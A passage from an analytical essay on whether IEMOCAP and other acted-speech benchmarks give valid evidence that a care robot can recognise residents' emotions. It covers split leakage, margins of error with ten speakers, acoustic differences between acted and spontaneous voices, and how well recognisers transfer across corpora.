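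The 81% figure is also harsher than the evidence behind it. It matches 21 of the 26 results in the tables by Antoniou and colleagues, who confirmed five systems. Eight of the 26 results had no public code. Antoniou and colleagues skipped two more because the systems were nearly identical to one they had confirmed, and some papers account for several results. They report outcomes for nine systems: five worked, three had code that would not run, and the ninth was Zhu and Li's, whose original figure they reproduced under its original protocol. Most of the 81% therefore consists of results that nobody could check, rather than results that somebody found to be wrong.

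For a certifier the difference matters less, because a score from a test that nobody can rerun is poor evidence either way. Chou attributes most of the trouble to IEMOCAP's release without an official split into training and test data. The dissertation's remedy is a fixed procedure of training on three sessions, tuning on the fourth, testing on the fifth, and rotating until every session has been the test set.

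### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Lin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Emotion as a Distribution*, collected recent results on the four-class subset along with each paper's own description of its test. They report weighted accuracy of about 78 to 80% for random splits, and unweighted accuracy of about 70 to 75% for tests that hold out a whole session. Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *From Generative to Discriminative*, tested a system that gets its words from a speech recogniser, as a robot would, whereas most studies that use words rely on transcripts typed by people. The table shows the two papers' results for tests in which the speakers were clearly new.

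| System | Input | Held out | Weighted accuracy | Unweighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDMMKD | voice and words | one speaker | 79.74% | 80.68% |
| Watawana and colleagues | voice, automatic transcript, previous turn | one session | 76.80% | 77.50% |
| EmoBridge | voice and words | speakers in five groups | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Lin and colleagues | voice and words | one session | 75.3% | 76.6% |
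| Watawana and colleagues | voice only | one session | 72.35% | 73.14% |
| emotion2vec | voice only | one session | 71.79% | not reported |

SDMMKD's test held out one speaker at a time, which made it slightly easier than the tests that held out a whole session. It left more data for training, and that data could include the partner's half of the test speaker's conversations. The papers on two other systems in the compilation by Lin and colleagues mention only "5-fold cross-validation", so it is unclear whether the same speakers appeared in both the training and test data.

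These scores have barely changed in five years. Antoniou and colleagues confirmed 78.15% accuracy for Cai and colleagues' 2021 system, with one speaker held out. Scores may not have much room to improve, because many of the labels are based on two votes out of three.

Watawana and colleagues also tested general-purpose audio models without training them on IEMOCAP. The best, Audio Flamingo 3, reached a macro F1 of 76.69, against 76.97 for their own trained system. (Macro F1 is an average over the emotion classes that penalises both missed emotions and emotions wrongly detected.) This is impressive if the model had not already been trained on the recordings. But IEMOCAP has circulated among laboratories since 2008, and a held-out actor is new to a model only if its developers did not use the corpus, so a certifier would have to ask them whether they did.

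### Every session has the same plays

Holding out a session removes two voices from the training data, but their lines remain because all five pairs performed the same three plays. A line that an actress speaks in the test also occurs in the training data, spoken by other actresses. If it is an angry line, most of them will have said it angrily. A system that receives the words can learn which lines go with which emotion, and it will score well on a new speaker by matching the words to the script.

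*Fusion approaches for emotion recognition from speech using acoustic and text-based features* (Pepino, Riera and colleagues, 2024) measured how the choice of test data affects scores by dividing the corpus in three ways. The turns were split at random, then by speaker, and then by speaker and script together, so that the last test used a script and actors absent from the training data. The random split inflated the results of both the voice system and the text system. Splitting by speaker removed the inflation for the voice system, but the text system still scored much higher than it did on an unseen script.

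The last split also leaves less data for training, which could have lowered the scores by itself. But the voice system's accuracy barely fell with the same loss of data, so memorized lines are the better explanation. With speakers and scripts both held out, the voice system had an unweighted accuracy of 56.0%, the text system 55.2%, and the two combined about 65%. Text no longer had the large lead over voice that earlier studies had found on IEMOCAP.

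A system that receives no transcript may still rely on the words. Pepino and colleagues tested only one kind of voice system, and newer ones use networks that represent the words as well as the tone. Watawana and colleagues, for instance, connect the sound-processing part of a speech recogniser to a language model, so even their "voice only" version may be able to recognise a line from a play. *Beyond Acoustic Emotion Recognition* (2026) cites earlier work in which scores were typically 10 to 20 points lower on unseen sentences than on unseen speakers.

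The four highest scores in the table all come from systems that use words. Some of their advantage over voice alone is legitimate, since what people say is evidence of how they feel. Watawana and colleagues gave transcripts to a language model that they had not trained on IEMOCAP, and it reached a macro F1 of 54.16, far above guessing. But holding out speakers or sessions still leaves the same plays in both the training and test data. It is unclear how much of the remaining advantage comes from knowing the plays.

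Some researchers test only on the improvised scenes, which removes the identical lines but not the shared situations. All the pairs improvised from the same eight scenarios, so a system could learn from the lost-bag scene that talk of luggage means anger.

### Words and voice in audio language models

UBTECH credits its emotion figure to a language model, so it matters whether such models respond to tone at all. An audio language model is a large language model that accepts sound as well as text. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduces LISTEN, a test of 7,939 multiple-choice questions designed to separate these models' use of tone from their use of words.

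LISTEN has four conditions. In the first, actors speak neutral sentences such as "It's eleven o'clock" in different emotional tones, so only the voice conveys the emotion. In the second, the words and voice express the same emotion. The third uses sarcastic television dialogue, in which the words and voice conflict, and the fourth uses laughs, sighs and other wordless sounds. In the first three, the models answered from the transcript alone, from the audio alone, and from both.

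Chen and colleagues tested six models, one of which accepted only text. On the neutral sentences, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest from audio alone, at 34.9%, and its typical mistake was to answer "neutral". Random guessing would score 12.5%, and always choosing the most common emotion would score 16.9%. When the models also received the transcript, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved to 41.7%, but Qwen2.5-Omni fell from 34.0% to 19.8%, apparently because the neutral words influenced it more than the voice did.

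Results were similar on the clips that came partly from IEMOCAP. When words and voice agreed, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.8% from reading, 37.6% from listening and 40.2% from both. On laughs and sighs cut from IEMOCAP, no model exceeded 22.7%, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 32.6%.

*When Vocal Tone and Literal Meaning Diverge* (2026) criticises LISTEN's reading scores because the labels describe how the actors delivered the lines, so a model that correctly judges a transcript to be neutral can be marked wrong. This is a fair objection to using LISTEN as a test of reading. It matters less for IEMOCAP accuracy, which researchers also compute from labels of the delivery.

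The 34.9% score has limits too, because the neutral sentences came from five other acted corpora, not IEMOCAP, and the models had no training on the task. In one of those corpora, CREMA-D, human listeners also missed more than half of the emotions from sound alone, so the gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and people on such clips may be smaller than it seems from the score alone.

Newer work shows large differences between models. In *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), Qwen2.5-Omni identified the speaking style 53.7% of the time, compared with about 20% for two other models and 14.3% for chance. Given a neutral sentence about the weather in seven styles, a model called Chroma answered "neutral" every time. Qwen2.5-Omni called the laughing version happy and the sad one sleepy, so its answers at least reflected the sound. *SpeechSense* (2026) reports gains of up to 50 points for audio models after training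 on speech with neutral wording.

Gemini 3 Pro beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on several of the emotion tests in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026). The most recent study, *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026), includes Gemini 3.8. According to its title, the models detect frustration but fail to take it into account, which is a different weakness from the one LISTEN found. LISTEN's figures therefore describe the models of 2025 and don't apply to a robot that runs on a newer one. A certifier can still use LISTEN's method by asking for a score on neutral wording from whatever model the robot contains.

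### Ten voices

IEMOCAP's 5,531 turns make its scores look more precise than they are. If every turn were an independent trial, an accuracy of 70% would have a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points. But the turns come from ten actors, so the sample size for a claim about new speakers is ten. A system that does poorly with one actor will do poorly on hundreds of that actor's turns.

Suppose a system's accuracy, worked out separately for each of the ten actors, averages 70% with a standard deviation of 6 points. The 95% interval for the average over all such speakers is

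70 ± 2.26 × 6 / √10 = 70 ± 4.3

where 2.26 is the multiplier from the t distribution for ten observations. The average for similar speakers could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 74%. The example is invented, but the spread is realistic. When Baah-Mensah and Owusu held out the ten speakers of the German corpus EMO-DB one at a time, their best model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.1 points across speakers, and other models' were mostly higher. On IEMOCAP, Watawana and colleagues found standard deviations of roughly 2 to 5 points between sessions, which they put down to some speakers being harder than others. Each session averages two actors, so single actors probably vary more.

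A care robot usually has one main user, and for one person the uncertainty is much greater. On the same figures, the 95% range for the next individual speaker is

70 ± 2.26 × 6 × √(1 + 1/10) = 70 ± 14.2

or about 56% to 84%. Both calculations assume that accuracy varies between speakers in a roughly bell-shaped way and that the ten are a random sample of the people in question. IEMOCAP's ten performers are at best a sample of people like themselves, so neither interval covers an eighty-year-old in her kitchen.

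So few speakers also make it hard to show that one system beats another. Lin and colleagues point out that, with the five sessions as the units, one standard kind of significance test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625. Five differences can favour one system or the other in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and the same system wins every session in two of them, which gives 2/32 = 0.0625. A new system could therefore win in all five sessions and still miss the usual threshold of 0.05.

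### What a stricter protocol can repair

Several of these faults are simple to fix. Researchers can agree on the subset, hold out both speakers and plays, tune on a session they don't test on, and publish the split with the code. They can report results separately for each actor and, as Antoniou and colleagues recommend, for the plays and the improvisations. They can also use Chou's method to score the turns that have no majority label. A speaker-independent score obtained this way would be fair evidence for premise 1, within the margins of error for ten speakers.

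Repeated use of the same recordings is harder to undo. Lin and colleagues chose their settings on separate sessions, but they acknowledge that they compared many variants of their system on the same five test sessions. Laboratories in this field have normally done the same for years. A method selected this way may work slightly better on these ten voices than on other people's, even if every experiment kept its training and test speakers apart.

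IEMOCAP has only ten speakers and three scripted plays, and changing the test protocol cannot add more. A maker could hire forty more actors and commission new scripts, which, on the figures above, would shrink the margin of error for the average from 4.3 points to about 1.9. This would give a more precise estimate of how well the robot recognises emotion in actors, but the same money might pay for recordings of the people who will use the robot.

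## How acted expression differs from spontaneous expression

Even a precise score with actors is relevant to residents only if premise 2 holds and acted expression is close enough to spontaneous expression. Researchers have compared acted and spontaneous voices since at least 1972 and have often disagreed, partly because they were defending different claims. Some claimed that the two differ on average, and others that they share many of the cues that reveal emotion, such as pitch and pauses. Both claims can be true. A maker needs the stronger claim that a test on acted voices can replace a test on spontaneous ones.

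### 1,877 sentences from 23 datasets

Juslin, Laukka and Bänziger (2017), in *The Mirror to Our Soul?*, collected 1,877 voice clips from 23 datasets in English, French, German, Dutch and Swedish. Each clip is a single sentence spoken by a healthy adult. By the counts in their appendix, 643 of the clips are acted, including 119 from EMO-DB but none from IEMOCAP. Most of the acted clips are set sentences of the kind that IEMOCAP's designers wanted to move away from. Juslin and colleagues class the other 1,234 clips as spontaneous, but at least 569 of these were elicited by laboratory tasks, such as trying to build an impossible Lego model. Most of the rest come from interviews and television.

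Six people, three of them speech experts, first rated how emotional each clip sounded on a scale from 0 to 4. The acted clips averaged 1.58 and the spontaneous ones 1.28. Both averages are low, and 781 clips scored 1 or less. The acted clips also had slightly better sound and slightly fewer words that suggested the emotion. Any of these differences might make acted speech sound different from spontaneous speech, so a fair comparison had to allow for them.

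For the first experiment, Juslin and colleagues drew 117 clips, about half of them acted, with equal shares of low, medium and high intensity. They asked 32 students to rate how genuine the emotion sounded, again from 0 to 4, where 2 meant a mixture of real and pretended. The spontaneous clips averaged 3.45 and the acted ones 2.66, which is still on the genuine side of the scale. The researchers had expected no difference once intensity was equal, but the gap only narrowed among the most intense clips. Sound quality, wording and pleasantness did not explain the ratings, so listeners must have noticed something else about the acted voices. The statistical test treated listeners, not clips, as its units, so it is better evidence of how other people would judge these 117 clips than of how they would judge new ones.

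The second experiment compared 13 acoustic features in 428 clips of anger, fear, happiness and sadness, all of low or medium intensity. Juslin and colleagues gave little weight to overall shifts, such as a slightly higher pitch in all the acted clips, because any two sets of recordings may differ in that way. They looked for features whose relation to emotion differed between acted and spontaneous clips. They found five among the low-intensity clips and three among the medium-intensity ones, whereas chance alone would produce about one across the 26 tests.

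The table uses their averages for low-intensity clips to show how many standard deviations higher happy voices score than sad ones on four of the features.

| Feature | Acted: happy minus sad | Spontaneous: happy minus sad |
|---|---|---|
| Average pitch | 1.04 | 0.61 |
| Range of pitch | 1.13 | 0.03 |
| Range of loudness | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Length of pauses | −0.41 | −0.45 |

Sad speakers pause longer than happy ones, by almost the same amount whether or not they are acting. Their pitch is also lower in both cases. But pitch range differs by more than a standard deviation between happy and sad actors, and hardly differs between happy and sad spontaneous speakers. A recogniser that learned from actors to treat a wide pitch range as a sign of happiness would probably overlook mild happiness in ordinary speech. The spontaneous figures come from only 25 happy and 28 sad clips, so each has a margin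 of error of about half a standard deviation, but that is too small to explain why the acted and spontaneous results for pitch range differ.

Spontaneous anger was faster than acted anger at low intensity, and spontaneous sadness had a wider range of loudness than acted sadness at medium intensity, so the actors were not simply exaggerating.

In the third experiment, 17 listeners heard 60 spontaneous clips and chose one of nine answers for each. Nobody knew what many of the speakers were expressing, so Juslin and colleagues measured agreement by the share of listeners who gave the most popular answer. This share was 72% for high-intensity clips, 58% for medium and 46% for low. They compare these figures with a chance level of 11%, which is too low because the most popular answer is identified only after the votes are counted. If 17 people answered at random, the most popular answer would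 get about 24% of the votes. Fleiss' kappa avoids this problem, and it fell from 0.43 for high-intensity clips to 0.17 for low-intensity ones.

Because these listeners heard no acted clips, Juslin and colleagues relied on earlier reviews for comparison. In those reviews, people identified acted emotions about as often as these listeners agreed on intense spontaneous ones. This comparison is rough, since the earlier tests used other clips and counted correct answers rather than agreement. But the experiment is good evidence that listeners can hear specific emotions in spontaneous expression as well as in acted expression. The results are less encouraging for a care robot, which will probably meet more mild emotion than intense emotion. Listeners agreed least on the mild clips, where their most common answers were contentment and boredom. For the intense clips, anger and sadness made up 69%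 of the answers.

### The same words on the radio and in re-enactment

The clips in those experiments came from different speakers saying different things, sometimes in different languages. A group in Göttingen kept the wording the same when it compared radio recordings of naturally occurring emotion with actors' portrayals (Jürgens, Hammerschmidt and Fischer, 2011, *Authentic and Play-Acted Vocal Emotion Expressions Reveal Acoustic Differences*). The group then tested how listeners responded to such pairs.

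The listening tests used 80 clips from interviews with 78 people talking about events such as a child's death, a lottery win or a danger they were facing. The researchers inferred the emotion from the situation, so talk of a loss, for example, counted as sadness. They then extracted about two seconds of speech whose words did not reveal the emotion, such as "I have known him for 43 years". Forty-two actors received a description of the situation and a transcript of the passage, but never heard the original and did not know which words the researchers would use. They could practise, repeat the passage as often as they liked and choose their best version.

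In *Encoding Conditions Affect Recognition of Vocally Expressed Emotions Across Cultures*, Jürgens, Drolet and colleagues (2013) played acted clips and radio clips to 40 people each in Germany, Romania and Indonesia. None of the Romanians or Indonesians spoke German. Listeners chose the right emotion out of four for 42.8% of the acted clips and 38.5% of the radio clips. Guessing would give 25% for either kind.

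That four-point gap combines two larger differences in opposite directions. In the group's statistical model, the odds of recognising anger were about 3.9 times higher when it was acted, while the odds of recognising sadness were about 1.8 times higher when it came from the radio. If listeners recognised radio anger half the time, for example, they would recognise acted anger about 80% of the time. Fear and joy showed no clear difference. The Germans did somewhat better overall, but the pattern was similar in all three countries, so it is unlikely to depend on knowing how German actors perform anger.

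Part of the advantage for acted anger may be a bias, because listeners in all three countries tended to call acted clips angry whatever emotion was expressed. They could tell whether a clip was acted or authentic only 58.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and leaned towards answering "authentic".

### Untrained speakers sound more authentic

Using professionally trained actors may not make acted emotion sound more authentic. In *Effect of Acting Experience on Emotion Expression and Recognition in Voice*, Jürgens, Grass and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people with no professional acting training, including students and teachers, to re-enact the same radio clips from the same descriptions. The 128 German listeners judged the untrained speakers to be authentic about 51% of the time, compared with about 42% for the professionals and 73% for the real radio speakers. They recognised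 the emotions about equally well in all three groups, at 46% for the radio clips, 45% for the professionals and 43% for the untrained speakers.

The sound of the clips helps to explain why the untrained speakers passed as authentic more often than the professionals. The professionals' vowels differed from those of the other two groups, which Jürgens and colleagues attributed to speech training. But both groups of performers varied their pitch more than the radio speakers did, and the untrained speakers were no closer to the original than the professionals. The standard deviation of pitch within a clip averaged 23 Hz for the radio speakers, 31 Hz for the professionals and 33 Hz for the untrained speakers.

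This result counts against Busso and Narayanan's advice to use experienced actors, but not decisively, because the untrained speakers were on average 14 years older than the professionals and the ages of the radio speakers were unknown. The result supports their other advice, to give performers a situation to imagine, because everyone in this experiment had one.

Jürgens and colleagues point out that the livelier melody may also come from reading rather than acting, since neither group had to memorise the text. If so, IEMOCAP may be closer to spontaneous speech than these re-enactments were, because its actors did not read their lines. But if acting is the cause, a recogniser trained on actors could systematically mistake ordinary speech for sad speech, because ordinary speech is flatter than acted speech and flat pitch is a common sign of sadness. A robot might then report quiet but contented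 residents as sad.

### Laughs and sobs

Listeners are a little better at spotting acting when there are no words. *Pupil dilation reflects the authenticity of received nonverbal vocalizations* reports that people told authentic from acted sounds 66% of the time, similar to the 65 to 72% found in earlier work. *The neural basis of authenticity recognition in laughter and crying* reports that listeners also found acted laughs and cries less arousing than authentic ones, which suggests that actors don't always exaggerate.

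The effect of acting depends on the emotion, as it does with anger and sadness in speech. In *Posed and spontaneous nonverbal vocalizations of positive emotions*, Kamiloğlu and Sauter had 201 listeners match sounds to 14 positive emotions, such as amusement and relief. The listeners did better with acted sounds for some emotions and with spontaneous sounds for others.

### Which speech sounds a classifier attends to

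People may fail to notice differences that affect software. In *The phonetic bases of vocal expressed emotion*, Dhamyal, Memon and colleagues (2019) looked for such differences by training a classifier on IEMOCAP and again on a corpus of podcasts and television programmes. The classifier had an attention mechanism, which gives more weight to the parts of a recording that help it choose an emotion. The researchers then identified which speech sounds received the most weight.

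The classifier gave more weight to vowels on IEMOCAP, while on the broadcast speech it gave more to fricatives such as "th", stops such as "t", and nasals such as "m" and "n". The differences were statistically significant for anger, happiness, sadness and the neutral state. Its accuracy was 72% on IEMOCAP and 52.4% on the broadcasts. Dhamyal and colleagues conclude that acted recordings have moderate to low validity as substitutes for natural ones.

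Their evidence is too weak for that conclusion. The two corpora had different speakers, topics and labellers, and Dhamyal and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control for the labellers. They checked that the overall mix of speech sounds was similar, but IEMOCAP's actors all performed the same three plays, so a preference for certain vowels might reflect a few recurring lines. Two acted corpora might differ just as much. *Acoustic analyses of the RAVDESS corpus of emotional stimuli* shows that the talker, the sentence and the intensity can all alter the acoustic cues even within one acted corpus. To isolate the effect of acting, researchers would need to run the same analysis on pairs of corpora of the same kind, or on re-enactments like those from Göttingen.

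### Ordinary speakers also manage their voices

The psychologist Klaus Scherer has questioned how often a purely spontaneous voice occurs, although comparisons like these use a spontaneous voice as the standard for actors. He distinguishes push effects, in which the body alters the voice, from pull effects, in which the speaker aims for a sound that the situation or the listener requires. For example, fear may tighten a woman's muscles and raise her pitch (push), and she may then steady her voice to avoid alarming her grandson (pull). Most everyday speech contains both effects, and Scherer considers actors' portrayals useful for studying pull.

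Juslin and colleagues treat the difference between acted and spontaneous expression as a matter of degree. According to *Emotion in Nonverbal Communication*, people can, with effort, hold back, delay or soften even brief bursts of emotional sound. Jürgens and colleagues call their radio clips "authentic" only in the sense that nobody had told the speakers what to express. The speakers knew they were being interviewed, and what they felt is unknown.

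So a maker can fairly object that critics compare actors with an ideal of unguarded emotion that a robot will seldom encounter. But this does not resolve the problem with premise 2, because social pressure can affect acted and everyday expression in opposite ways. An actor playing a furious passenger tries to make the fury clear, whereas a resident who tells a nurse she is fine, because she does not want to be a nuisance, tries to hide her distress. Although both are managing their voices, a recogniser that does well with the actor may still miss the resident's distress.

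### Intensity and the choice of clips

Another defence of acted recordings is that the gap between acted and spontaneous expression comes from how researchers choose their material. Researchers usually tell actors to portray strong emotions, while many spontaneous datasets come from group discussions or broadcasts, where people restrain themselves. Mild emotions are harder to tell apart, whether or not they are acted. On this account, a test on acted clips of mild emotion would be a reasonable guide to how well a system recognises mild emotion in spontaneous speech.

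Intensity explains part of the gap between acted and spontaneous expression. In Juslin and colleagues' first experiment, the difference in how genuine the voices sounded remained at every level of intensity, so intensity explains listeners' agreement on an emotion better than it explains genuineness. Matching clips by intensity is right for finding out what acting does to a voice, but a certifier has to consider the residents a robot will serve. If they express themselves more mildly than actors do, that is one of the differences premise 2 has to cover.

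The way researchers select acted clips can also exaggerate the gap between acted and spontaneous expression. In *The Sound of Emotional Prosody*, a review of nearly three decades of research, Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell (2024) point out that many researchers discard acted clips whose emotion judges recognise poorly. The remaining clips vary less acoustically, and the voices are probably more stereotyped. This applies to EMO-DB's original release and perhaps to the usual IEMOCAP subset.

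The selection of spontaneous clips probably has the opposite effect. Juslin and colleagues used existing annotations to find the passages most likely to be emotional, and the Göttingen group took its clips from interviews about deaths and lottery wins. Both sets contain far more emotion than everyday speech in a care home. They may therefore sound more like acting than residents do, in which case these experiments understate the difference between acted speech and the speech a care robot would encounter.

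In a 2021 field study by Juslin's group, the speakers and a group of listeners rated 384 voice clips recorded outside the laboratory. They agreed on the emotion about five times as often as expected by chance, and more often when it was intense. The acoustic patterns also differed between emotions, so everyday voices do contain cues that a recogniser could use. Nearly three quarters of the clips had moderate to high intensity, which suggests that earlier spontaneous datasets were weak partly because of where researchers had recorded them.

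The same study found mixed emotions in 41% of the clips, but listeners usually heard only one of the two emotions. An actor told to be sad has no particular reason to produce such a mixture, although one could arise in IEMOCAP's longer scenes.

### Whether a test on actors can stand in

Acted and spontaneous voices differ on average in how genuine they sound and in some of their acoustic patterns. They also have much in common. For example, sad voices of both kinds have lower pitch and longer pauses. Listeners recognise emotions in both at above-chance rates, even in a language they do not speak.

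A test on actors could replace a test on residents only if scores on actors predicted scores on residents for each emotion. The Göttingen results count against this, at least for human listeners. Listeners' overall scores on acted and radio clips differed by only four points, but the acted clips overstated how well they recognised anger and understated how well they recognised sadness, which is one of the emotions care staff most need to know about. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every score would not correct both errors. Software may make different mistakes from people, so these results are a reason to doubt the substitution, but they don't measure how badly a robot would do.

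Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues reviewed the field and found no consensus on how each emotion sounds, so a robot maker cannot yet argue from theory that actors and residents must both produce the same known pattern.

Juslin and colleagues would accept acted recordings if listeners cannot tell them from spontaneous speech and their acoustic patterns match those of the same emotion expressed spontaneously. The untrained speakers in Göttingen show why both conditions matter. Listeners could not reliably identify their anger, fear and joy as acted, so most of their recordings would have passed a check by ear alone. But the speakers' pitch varied about 40% more than that of the people on the radio.

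The acoustic check requires spontaneous recordings for comparison, preferably from people like the robot's future users. Such recordings are still uncommon. In *Brief speech samples reveal emotional states in daily life*, Koch, Harari and colleagues, who collected short recordings on people's smartphones, note that most evidence linking speech and emotion comes from controlled laboratory settings.

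## How recognisers perform outside the recordings they were built on

Researchers have also tested premise 2 on recognisers instead of human listeners. Some train and test one design of recogniser on actors, then train and test it again on people who are not acting. This shows whether unacted speech is harder to recognise even for a system that has learned from it. Others train a recogniser on one corpus and test it on another, which shows whether what it learned transfers. A maker who trained a robot on actors and sold it to care homes would be relying on this transfer.

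### Emergency calls in France

In *End-to-End Speech Emotion Recognition*, Deschamps-Berger, Lamel and Devillers (2021) developed a recogniser for a French medical emergency line. It was meant to show call-takers an estimate of the caller's emotion, which is close to what a care robot does when it messages a carer. They chose their network's design using IEMOCAP's improvised scenes, then trained and tested the same design on real calls. Both tests had four classes and were speaker-independent. Unweighted accuracy was 63.0% on the actors and 45.6% on the callers, where guessing would give 25%.

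Newer networks would probably do better on both, but the comparison is still useful because the callers had real emergencies and nothing in the call reminded them they were being recorded. The 17-point drop can't all be attributed to acting, though, because much else changed too.

| | Improvised IEMOCAP | Emergency calls |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English | French |
| Sound | studio, 16 kHz | telephone, 8 kHz |
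| Average clip | 4.4 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Speakers | 10 | 485 |
| Emotions | anger, happiness, sadness, neutral | anger, fear, positive, neutral |
| Accuracy, four classes | 63.0% | 45.6% |
| Accuracy, anger and neutral only | 81.1% | 76.9% |

Half of the call clips last 1.1 seconds or less, so the network's input was often only a few words. Tuning the network's design on IEMOCAP also favoured the acted recordings. The number of speakers should have favoured the calls, since a system trained on hundreds of voices ought to cope better with a new one.

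The choice of emotions probably matters a great deal. When Deschamps-Berger and colleagues kept only anger and neutral, which both sets share, the gap shrank to about four points. Gaps tend to be smaller on easier tasks, but the network's margin over guessing on the calls also rose from 54% of its margin on IEMOCAP with four classes to 86% with two. Fear is harder to tell from anger than sadness is, because frightened and angry people are both agitated. The network also did poorly at separating positive calls from negative ones, at 69.2%, and a care robot would need to make that distinction.

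Deschamps-Berger and colleagues partly blame uncertain labels for the low score on calls, but their own figures don't support this very well. Two labellers agreed on the callers' emotions with a kappa of 0.61, compared with 0.27 among the raters of IEMOCAP. The two values are not strictly comparable because the categories and procedures differed, but the labels for the calls do not look worse. The researchers also excluded 322 callers who sounded neutral throughout, which a robot could not do.

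### Children talking to a robot dog

A much older corpus contains speech addressed to a robot. Schuller, Steidl and Batliner (2009), in *The INTERSPEECH 2009 Emotion Challenge*, describe recordings of 51 German children, aged 10 to 13, giving commands to Sony's robot dog Aibo. The children thought the dog was responding to them, but a hidden operator steered it through a fixed sequence of actions and sometimes made it disobey. In some tasks it walked straight towards a supposedly poisoned cup, according to *On Laughter and Speech-Laugh, Based on Observations of Child-Robot Interaction* (2019). The children were not acting, but the experimenters deliberately provoked them, so their speech is elicited rather than fully spontaneous.

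Five linguistics students labelled every word in the FAU Aibo corpus. A majority of them judged 39,169 of the 48,401 words neutral, 101 joyful and 84 angry. An emphatic tone (2,528 words) and "motherese", the voice people use with babies and pets (1,260), were more common than joy or anger, though someone planning a corpus for actors would be unlikely to ask for either.

Schuller and colleagues grouped the words into 18,216 short stretches of speech for the 2009 challenge, the first public competition in speech emotion recognition, and kept all of them. Entrants trained their recognisers on recordings of children from one school and were scored on recordings of children from another. The easier task was to separate negative speech from the rest, and the harder one was to sort speech into five classes. Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2025) tested 43 voice models on the same tasks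 in *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*. The table gives unweighted accuracies.

| | Two classes | Five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 20% |
| Organisers' baseline, 2009 | 67.7% | 38.2% |
| Winners, 2009 | 70.3% | 41.7% |
| Best entries combined, 2009 | 71.2% | 44.0% |
| Best models, 2025 study | 71.7% | 45.4% |

After 15 years of deep learning, the best single model beats the 2009 winners by 1.4 points on the first task and 3.7 points on the second. These small gains overstate the improvement, because Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues deliberately picked the settings that worked best on the test children.

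Earlier experiments with FAU Aibo had produced much higher scores. Schuller and colleagues report four-class accuracy above 65% when only speech on which most labellers agreed was kept, and close to 80% when only very typical examples were kept. So recordings of children who were not acting can give a score as good as the best on IEMOCAP, if researchers remove the difficult speech. Some of the difference between 80% and 38% comes from using five classes instead of four, but a lot of it clearly comes from selection. The usual IEMOCAP test discards almost half of the corpus, so a certifier who compares it with a test on complete recordings will overestimate the effect of acting.

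### From one corpus to another

In the experiment most directly relevant to a robot trained on actors, Deschamps-Berger and colleagues trained their network on IEMOCAP's anger and neutral clips and tested it on the same two classes in the emergency calls. Its unweighted accuracy was 61.9%, compared with 76.9% for the network trained on calls. Guessing would give 50%, so the network trained on actors had less than half the other network's advantage over guessing. The researchers caution that they can't tell how much of the difference came from the change of language and task.

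Recognisers also lose a lot of accuracy when they are trained on one acted corpus and tested on another. In *SETEAB*, published in September 2026, Vo, Hoang and Do trained small recognisers on each of four corpora and tested them on the other three. They used IEMOCAP, RAVDESS, the British acted corpus SAVEE, and MELD, a set of clips from the television comedy *Friends*. Their best system had a mean weighted accuracy of 37.5% over the 12 pairings. Trained on IEMOCAP, it scored 48.3% on RAVDESS, 44.2% on SAVEE and 35.0% on MELD. The paper does not give the number of emotions in these tests. If there were four, as is usual, guessing would score about 25% on clips evenly divided among them.

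*Distilled HuBERT for Mobile Speech Emotion Recognition* (Ismail, 2025) tests a compact recogniser for phones, built on IEMOCAP. It scored 75.5% on held-out IEMOCAP clips, although the random split put the same actors in the training and test sets, and 46.6% on RAVDESS. In RAVDESS, it recognised 99% of the angry clips but only 27% of the sad ones, and the published averages imply that it recognised about 1% of the happy ones. It tended to classify happy voices as angry and sad voices as neutral, so it distinguished agitated speakers from calm ones but not pleased speakers from displeased ones. Ismail blames the theatrical acting in RAVDESS, which is plausible, but the sentences, accents and studio also differed.

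Experiments like these provide little evidence about premise 2, whatever their results, because everyone in them is acting. A failure shows that the recogniser depended on peculiarities of its training corpus, while a success might only mean that actors share conventions for sounding angry or sad, which residents have no reason to follow. The failures still help in interpreting the emergency-call result. If a recogniser's performance can drop this much between one group of actors and another, a similar drop between actors and callers need not be due to acting.

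Recognisers that receive both sound and words transfer better. *M4SER* describes a system that had an unweighted accuracy of 62.2% on IEMOCAP after training on MELD, and 80.1% after training on IEMOCAP itself. When it was trained on IEMOCAP and tested on MELD, its weighted accuracy was 57.3%. A program that always answered "neutral" would score about the same, since roughly 57% of MELD's clips in those four classes are neutral. The system's weighted F1 was 55.5, compared with about 41 for always answering "neutral", so it was doing more than that, though this can't be seen from the accuracy alone.

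*M4SER* also reports 75.9% for transfer from MELD to IEMOCAP, but only after further training on 60 labelled IEMOCAP clips of each emotion. Because IEMOCAP has only ten actors, those 240 clips probably included the same voices, and perhaps the same scripted lines, as the test clips. The further training raised the score by nearly 14 points, which is impressive for so little data. To do the same in a care home, however, someone would first have to collect and label 60 examples of each emotion, such as anger, from a resident.

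The reverse transfer, from people who are not acting to actors, works surprisingly well. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues trained models to recognise four emotions in podcasts and tested them on IEMOCAP and EMO-DB. Before tuning, the best model had an unweighted accuracy of 60.9% on new podcast speakers, 61.7% on IEMOCAP and 80.6% on EMO-DB, although it had trained on English and EMO-DB is German. Recognisers normally lose accuracy on an unfamiliar corpus, but this one did not, and the researchers conclude that the acted corpora are much easier. A certifier who saw only the EMO-DB score would overestimate the model's accuracy on podcasts by about 20 points.

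The same experiment gives some support for using IEMOCAP to compare methods. Models that did well on podcasts mostly did well on IEMOCAP too, with a rank correlation of 0.84. Ten of the 43 models had learned nothing and scored at chance, which inflates the correlation. Even so, the models' ranking seems to carry over better than their accuracy.

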